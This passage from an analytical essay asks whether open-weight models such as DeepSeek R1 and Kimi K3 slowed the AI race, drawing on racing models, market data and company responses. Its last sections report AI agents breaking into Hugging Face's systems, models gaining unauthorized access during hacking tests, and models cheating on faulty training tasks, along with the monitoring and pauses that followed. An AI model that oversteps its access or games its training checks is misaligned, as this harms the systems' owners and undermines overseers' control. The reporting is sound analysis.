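The number of competitors matters as much as the prize. If a free model drives one of three developers out, the remaining two slow down considerably. If it helps a fourth developer become an equal of the other three, all four speed up to the maximum. This last result depends on Gan's assumption that the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are, so each bears less of the danger from its own recklessness when a fourth joins. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, the required reduction falls slightly, from 8.3 to 8.0 percent, and each developer may do a little less research. The chance of catastrophe still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

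An open-weight developer that trails by months is a weaker rival than one level with the leaders. By Gan's formula, a developer six months behind three evenly matched leaders would have about an 18 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with about 27 percent for each leader. A developer that gives its models away may not be competing for that prize at all.

### Publishing everything, and publishing late

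The last row of the table appears to give the strongest support for open models. If every developer publishes its findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. There is then no contest to win, and each developer's research adds to a danger that all of them face equally. Each therefore takes the whole danger into account and slows to the pace they would have chosen together.

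Gan warns that real releases fall short of this ideal. They come late, developers keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic developers publish. A delay gives the publisher a head start for as long as the delay lasts. If one developer leads two level rivals by L months, its chance of the prize is

e^(κL) ÷ (e^(κL) + 2).

| Lead | None | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
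|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the prize | 33% | 37% | 40% | 48% | 55% |

A four-month lead adds a seemingly modest seven or so percentage points to a developer's chance of winning, but the first month adds 1.7 points, exactly as it would if developers never published anything. Publishing four months late limits a developer's lead without making the first months of that lead less valuable, so it might leave much of the incentive to race in place. The size of the effect also depends on κ, which measures how much early arrival matters. If κ were twice as large, a four-month lead would give a 48 percent chance of winning.

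Gan's result for complete publication holds only if the leaders themselves publish. In 2026 the leading closed developers published neither their weights nor most of their methods, and the free models came from followers. Open weights also fall short of Gan's ideal of complete publication because they leave out the research behind the model. Papers such as DeepSeek's on reinforcement learning come closer. A free model from a follower therefore does little to remove the contest among leaders, and this result is not evidence that open-weight models slow the leaders down.

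### Openness that tightens the race

In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom worried that openness would strengthen the reason to build the next model. He defined openness as releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. If every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mostly from computing power and data, so more developers will be close to the frontier when the most advanced systems arrive.

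Bostrom thought a closer race would be dangerous for two reasons. A developer might need to pause to make its system safe. If that work takes six months and a less careful rival is four months behind, pausing gives up the lead. Safety measures might also make a system slower or less capable, and only a developer with a long lead could accept that and stay ahead. But he also saw an advantage in openness, which would make a small group less likely to control advanced AI alone. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), a response to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, called the fear of such concentration justified.

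Bostrom was less sure that openness would speed up research, and concluded that the net effect of a general push toward it on the pace of progress was unclear. Publishing removes some of the profit that pays for research, but some rewards remain. The originator of an idea has a head start while others learn to use it, doing research helps a company understand other people's discoveries, and a free product can raise sales of a complementary product. Less secrecy also means less duplicated work.

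Bostrom and Gan both expect openness to narrow the gap between developers, but they reach opposite conclusions because they consider different degrees of openness. If developers share everything immediately, no one can gain a lead, so no one has a reason to chase one. If they share most things but keep the last step private, a lead is possible but small, and a developer can lose it by pausing for a few months. Bostrom discusses a case like this, in which the winner adds one final insight to a body of shared ideas. Today's mix of secretive leaders and followers that release free models is much closer to that case than to Gan's ideal of sharing everything immediately.

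Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already modeled the safety concern mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

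If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader can be careful only up to the point where the second team would find it worthwhile to take more risk and overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

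Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster because it shrinks the expected gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is full, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 80 percent with four. Information can also raise the risk, which in this model is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the present market, by contrast, each developer can buy access to its rivals' models and test them.

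This model gives little reason to blame free followers for the risks that current leaders take. With public information, only the gap between the first and second teams matters. As long as several closed developers are nearly level and open-weight models trail them by months, the open follower is not the second team, so removing it would not change the winner's choice. Removing it could matter if one closed developer had a long lead over the others, because the open follower might then be its closest rival.

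A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, questioned how well these arguments fit AI, suggesting that teams may need some safety to build anything that works in the real world. That point is persuasive for faults customers notice, but less so for rare failures that appear only after a team has won.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) recalls that its author and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected advanced AI to consist of algorithms and did not yet know how much computing it would need. They thought anyone with an open model could become a frontier laboratory. Users can adapt an open model, so the essay goes too far in arguing that people can now use one but not improve on it, but few could afford to train the next model. Open weights therefore add fewer serious competitors than Bostrom's argument suggests.

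The essay puts closed developers about six months ahead of open-weight models. In Bostrom's example, that lead would be just enough for the safety work, provided that no closed rival was less than six months behind.

### Prizes that lower prices do not remove

A price war reduces what customers pay, but governments and some developers want a lead for reasons that have little to do with customers. A commenter on Taylor's post suggested that a government might believe the first country to gain a large enough lead in AI will win every later military or economic competition. The government's gain would then depend on reaching a threshold, whereas Taylor assumed a steady increase in revenue.

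If a lead has to reach some threshold to be decisive, a free follower could either encourage or discourage spending. Suppose a government thinks it needs a twelve-month lead. If free models trail its own developers by eighteen months, its current effort is enough. If they trail by six, it has to spend much more or give up on a decisive lead. A government that believes the race is near its final stage would probably spend more, while one that thinks it will always lose its lead might look for other kinds of defence.

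Free models could also make winning less valuable. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if rivals can easily steal the winner's weights, the winner will not stay ahead for long. Winning is then worth less, and losing is less frightening. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, less fear of losing amounts to lower enmity, which makes the leader more careful.

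An open-weight follower weakens the reason to build the next model less than theft does. A thief gets the leader's newest model, while the follower releases something like the model the leader had several months earlier. A government that expects to use its advantage quickly, for example to break into an adversary's networks before the adversary can repair them, may care little that everyone will have similar tools half a year later. One that expects its advantage to accumulate over many years has more reason to be discouraged.

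A government may also replace the money that private investors withdraw. An essay in Palladium describes cheap Chinese models as an economic attack that could destroy American developers' incentive to invest, with serious consequences for military supremacy. Officials who accept that argument are unlikely to let the race slow down. They could subsidize their own developers, or restore some of those developers' expected profits by discouraging the use of foreign models. Dean Ball, whose prediction of a slowdown assumed private investment, has suggested that the Trump administration might discourage foreign open-weight models through regulation and uncertainty.

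The other prize is AI that speeds up AI research. A developer gets this benefit by using its own model, so the model's market price matters little. In Gan's scenario, research runs ten times as fast at the end of the dangerous period as at the beginning, for the same amount of computing. A fixed lead in months then becomes a growing lead in capability. Suppose two developers follow the same path four months apart. When the second starts, the first has covered about 6 percent of the distance. When the first finishes, the second has covered about 41 percent.

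A free model partly evens this out, because followers can use it for their own research. But by Gan's formula, a model at the 41 percent point speeds research up by a factor of about 2.6, compared with ten for the leader's finished model. A free model that is four months old would therefore be a poor substitute when the lead mattered most.

Gan's growth rates are assumptions, and research may speed up much less if computing power or experiments are the bottleneck. Still, a developer that believes in this prize will see falling prices mainly as a fundraising problem. How serious that problem is depends on how many investors and governments share the belief and are willing to fund the work.

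## How AI companies responded to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, are the closest thing to a test of whether a free rival slows the leading AI companies. Both models scored close to the best closed models of their day, and their known dates make it possible to see what investors, customers and competitors did next. The test is weak, though, because there are only two cases and the industry was changing quickly for other reasons.

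### A cheap rival and an expensive one

DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. Taboga compares these prices with OpenAI's at the time in an October 2026 paper about the R1 and Kimi K3 releases. R1 cost about 1/27 as much as o1-preview, its closest competitor on reasoning tasks, and a little over a fifth as much as GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model.

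Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July 2026. K3 generated about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, twice as many as the typical model, but the tests still cost 29 percent less to run on K3 than on Sol and 35 percent less than on Claude Opus 4.8. However, K3 was the slowest of the six models Taboga compared and less than half as fast as Sol.

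R1 therefore gave people reason to think that strong models might be far cheaper to build and run than they had assumed. K3 was evidence that another company could make such models.

### How investors reacted

Taboga compared closing prices on 24 and 27 January 2025 (consecutive trading days) and on 15 and 17 July 2026. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but investors reacted only after the first usage figures and outside analyses appeared.

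| Change in price | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |

In 2025 the losses were concentrated among chip companies, because a cheaper way to build models might mean the industry needed fewer chips. In 2026 Zhipu and MiniMax lost the most. Like Moonshot, they sell models close to the frontier, and they have few other businesses. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until Moonshot released K3.

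These are raw price changes, and Taboga does not treat them as effects of the two releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, chip shares were already falling, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Other news may have partly offset or added to a release's effect, so the figures are not upper limits on that effect. The two episodes also differ partly because Zhipu and MiniMax went public in January 2026, after R1's release, so nobody knows how far R1 would have pushed down their shares.

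The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic bear most directly on the prize for leading. They come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where traders bet on what the companies will be worth once they list. These markets are thin, so the figures are weak evidence, but falls of 5.0 and 1.8 percent do not suggest that most of the prize was lost. Shares in other open-weight developers fell much further, and those developers need investors to cover their losses. K3 may have hurt Zhipu's ability to fund its next free model more than Anthropic's ability to fund its next closed one.

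Investors were still interested in companies that give models away. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong at about $30 billion, a hundred times its annual revenue.

Analysts were divided about K3. According to Fortune (2026), Patrick Moorhead called the market's response an overreaction "shockingly similar" to the one in 2025, but he also saw a challenge to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reported that K3 had revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, although analysts still expected demand for computing to rise.

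### Usage and prices afterwards

Taboga also estimated weekly usage on OpenRouter. The closed models counted here are those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US companies | Everything else | Closed models' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
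| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The closed models lost most of their share while their volume grew nearly fortyfold. Taboga concludes that cheap models enlarged the market more than they took customers from the leaders. This is probably right for 2025, when the closed models' share barely moved. Almost all of the decline in share came in the first half of 2026, a year or more after R1. K3 had been available for only a few days by the last week in the table.

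Growth in closed-model usage slowed from nearly fourteenfold in the first year to an annual rate of about eightfold in the following six months. Without cheap alternatives, some of the other 45 trillion tokens might have gone to closed models, but much of that usage probably exists only because it is cheap.

Some customers did leave. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that two American companies used Kimi K2.5 to develop their own models. The coding company Cursor based its Composer 2 model on it, and the AI laboratory Thinking Machines used its outputs to fine-tune Inkling, an open-weight model. An open model can therefore give a leading company new competitors at home as well as abroad.

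On 30 July, two weeks after Moonshot announced K3, OpenAI cut the prices of two models it had launched three weeks earlier. It cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model, by about 80 percent to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. It cut the price of Terra, the middle model, by 20 percent to $2 and $12, which made it cheaper than K3. OpenAI did not change the price of Sol, its best model.

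OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits efficiency for the price cuts and does not mention open rivals. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. OpenAI reports that two recent improvements lowered the cost of serving the model by 20 percent and made token generation 15 percent more efficient, which together would cut costs by about 30 percent at most. The years of earlier improvements OpenAI describes may explain the rest of Luna's 80 percent price cut, but the company may also have accepted a thinner margin.

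In 2025 closed developers had mostly kept each model at its launch price until a successor replaced it. A cut after three weeks is more like what one would expect in a mature market. The cut applied only to the models that compete with cheap open ones, which fits the earlier pattern of steep discounts just behind the frontier and stable prices at the frontier.

### Profit from products and services

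Taboga's main thesis is that open-weight models move profit around the industry without eliminating it, as Linux did. Customers of a closed developer buy a service that includes the model, a harness (software that calls the model repeatedly and handles its mistakes), connections to tools and current information, the computing capacity to answer quickly, and contractual promises about security and data. Publishing a model's weights doesn't give a competitor the other parts of this service.

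Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American. Taboga takes this as a sign that a strong model is not a complete product. But Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so no other company could help serve K3. The pause is good evidence that Moonshot was short of chips, but weaker evidence about open-weight models, which any host with enough machines can serve after their release.

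Share prices give the thesis some support. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open-weight models, lost little after K3, and Xiaomi gained 3.9 percent. Taboga attributes this to their cloud services, devices and existing customers. These companies are also much larger and more diversified than Zhipu, so trouble in AI would move their shares less even if their other businesses did not protect their AI profits. Alphabet has its own chips, cloud and distribution, but its shares fell further than Anthropic's futures, which counts against the thesis. Taboga acknowledges that the American evidence is less clear.

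Narayanan and Kapur reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with six older industries that needed heavy investment, including railways, telecoms and airlines. Most companies that built the infrastructure ended up with thin margins, while the industries that used it captured most of the value. The two partial exceptions were cloud computing, which made it costly for customers to leave, and chip manufacturing, where TSMC came close to a monopoly on the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect AI developers to earn lasting profits from products, not from selling tokens. They point out that ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue.

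They do not think higher sales volume would be enough. To recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years at a net margin of 5 percent, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in revenue each year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output.

AI companies also have good reasons not to rely on their products to keep customers. OpenAI's store for custom chatbots failed to hold customers the way Windows programs did. Established software companies such as Salesforce hold much of the data that could tie a business to an AI supplier. Large buyers can insist on contracts that let them leave, and Microsoft and Google can bundle AI into software their customers already pay for. Taboga adds that the computing capacity used to run models could also become a commodity if Chinese chipmakers became serious competitors.

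Moving profit into products may change the race without ending it. It is hard for a rival to win over a customer who has built a workflow around one company's agents and their stored history and permissions. Narayanan and Kapur think an AI "digital worker" that knows how every team operates could become nearly impossible to replace. If so, a company would gain a lot by installing one first. Developers might then care less about small benchmark leads and more about launching products early, which could leave less time for testing.

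### Spending after the releases

Demand for AI chips did not fall after either release. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so investors who sold its shares after R1 because they expected weaker demand were wrong, at least over that period. OpenAI's and Anthropic's research and training budgets also kept growing rapidly.

This counts against Ball's prediction that open-weight models deter capital spending, if he meant that spending would visibly fall. It does not show that spending rose because of R1. Developers book much of their computing a year or more ahead, so they had probably settled much of their 2025 spending before R1 came out. Reasoning models and agents also use far more tokens per task than earlier chatbots, which would have raised demand for computing anyway.

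Nvidia's revenue is also a poor measure of racing, because it includes the chips that run free models. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, says in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* that cheaper tokens will raise demand for running models, and that users run the open ones on rented servers. Chip sales could therefore keep rising even if the leaders cut back on developing new models. The leaders' research spending is a better measure, but it can show at most that a strong free rival did not prevent a very rapid increase in that spending.

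It is too early to say even that much about K3, since contracts signed in response to it would mostly affect spending in 2027. A squeeze could also come much later. Narayanan and Kapur note that American railways earned an estimated 15 percent a year until 1860, while capacity still lagged demand, and that many later went bankrupt. Computing was scarce in 2026, much as track was in the railways' early decades.

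### Release dates

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced K3, and Opus 5 went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic could not have trained such a model in eight days, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, written just after K3 appeared, already listed Opus 5 and GPT-6 among the systems that American developers were building. At most, K3 brought forward the launch of a nearly finished model. Some commentators suspect that American developers keep trained models in reserve for such moments, but Taboga says that no public evidence confirms this.

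The timing could easily be a coincidence. Leading closed models were appearing about every 51 days on average, so there was about a one-in-six chance that one would arrive within eight days after any given date.

A better-documented response came in December 2025, to rivals with closed models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees after competitors launched new models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares 'code red'* (2025). *OpenAI's Altman declares 'code red' to better ChatGPT* (Jin, 2025) reported that OpenAI was delaying other products to improve ChatGPT. It also reported that Altman promised a new reasoning model the following week, which he said was ahead of Google's latest Gemini. This fits the economic models in the previous section, in which the strongest reason to hurry comes from a rival at the same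 level. An analyst quoted by Axios predicted that K3 would also trigger "some code red for some".

In the year after R1, American companies published more open-weight models. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models, some small enough to run on a home computer, and Nvidia released its Nemotron 3 family along with some of the training data. Google continued to release its small Gemma models. These models competed with the Chinese ones in the cheap part of the market, while OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed. Both companies released open models in addition to racing at the frontier, and the releases took little away from that race.

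### What executives said about open rivals

Executives at American AI companies took the open models seriously as competitors. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that these companies were "clearly worried". He argued that their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)). Mozilla supports open models, so he is not neutral.

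Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to R1 by calling for tighter limits on a rival, and did not suggest that Anthropic would invest less. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies able to build models near the frontier, and that this made export controls on chips even more important.

He took a similar position after K3. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes him as calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and saying that his main concern was an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States. Elsewhere Anthropic has written that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Falling token prices do not reduce the value of that lead, and a strong Chinese model makes it look less secure, which is a reason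 to spend more.

Amodei has commercial reasons to talk this way, because export controls and limits on Chinese developers would also protect Anthropic's sales. His statements are therefore better evidence of what Anthropic wanted from governments than of what drove its spending.

### What slowed the laboratories in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work within weeks of K3's release. If falling prices were the cause, these slowdowns would be the best evidence that commoditization slows AI racing.

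OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 18 August 2026). The break-in happened before Moonshot announced K3. OpenAI also required its strictest security for any work on Astra, its next group of models, because it judged that they might have a critical level of hacking ability. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard, and OpenAI moved safety work to the secure systems first.

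Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause. Its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built software that monitors models as they work and blocks attempts to escape the test environment. Most training had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic told Axios that some of the pauses were meant to give it time to add this monitoring and strengthen isolation (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

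Anthropic had already slowed down in April, three months before K3. It froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month because many were faulty. Models could pass some of them by cheating, and a model that learns to cheat in training may behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks and reinstated them only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features.

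None of these accounts mentions lower prices or open rivals. A company under commercial pressure might prefer to cite safety, but other details fit the safety explanation better. The companies stopped particular kinds of risky work and set security conditions for restarting it. A company short of money would be more likely to cut its largest costs. Anthropic was buying extra computing capacity in the same quarter because it could not meet demand, and it released Opus 5 in July and a new Fable model at the start of September.

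The April freeze is some evidence of racing. Anthropic says it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them, as one would expect from a developer in a hurry. However, its account doesn't link any hurry to open models.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he wanted the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He said commercial incentives could make the risks worse, which is consistent with the claim that profit drives racing, but he did not suggest that those incentives had weakened.

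Chinese state media offered a commercial explanation for Amodei's proposal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily called the proposal and other American executives' support for it "a response to Chinese competition" and to regulatory pressure. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made a similar argument in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. Amodei's proposal includes measures to slow China, which he hopes will widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. Both a company that feared cheap competitors and one that sincerely wanted more room to be careful would want those measures, so the proposal doesn't show which motive mattered more.

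Competition from open models did not make the leading AI companies willing to slow down alone. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that the American lead over China limits how far companies in democratic countries can slow. President Trump opposed slowing for the same reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Professor Ethan Mollick, quoted by Big Technology, thought Kimi K3 might lead the US government to question whether to delay American models with pre-release reviews.

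The limit is easy to calculate. Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead of a follower and slows to a fraction *s* of its former speed, while the follower keeps going at the leader's old speed. The follower draws level after

L ÷ (1 − s)

months. A leader with a six-month lead that slows to half speed is caught after twelve months, by which time it has covered six months' worth of progress and gained six months for safety work. If it stops completely, it is caught after six months and has again gained six. The most it can gain before losing its lead is the lead itself.

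A two-week pause fits easily within a lag of two to ten months, but the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for before models reach critical levels of capability does not. This comparison is too pessimistic if followers depend on the leaders for training data and ideas, because a pause by the leaders would then slow the followers too. It is too optimistic for a company pausing alone, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were nearly level and a closed rival could overtake it well before an open one did.
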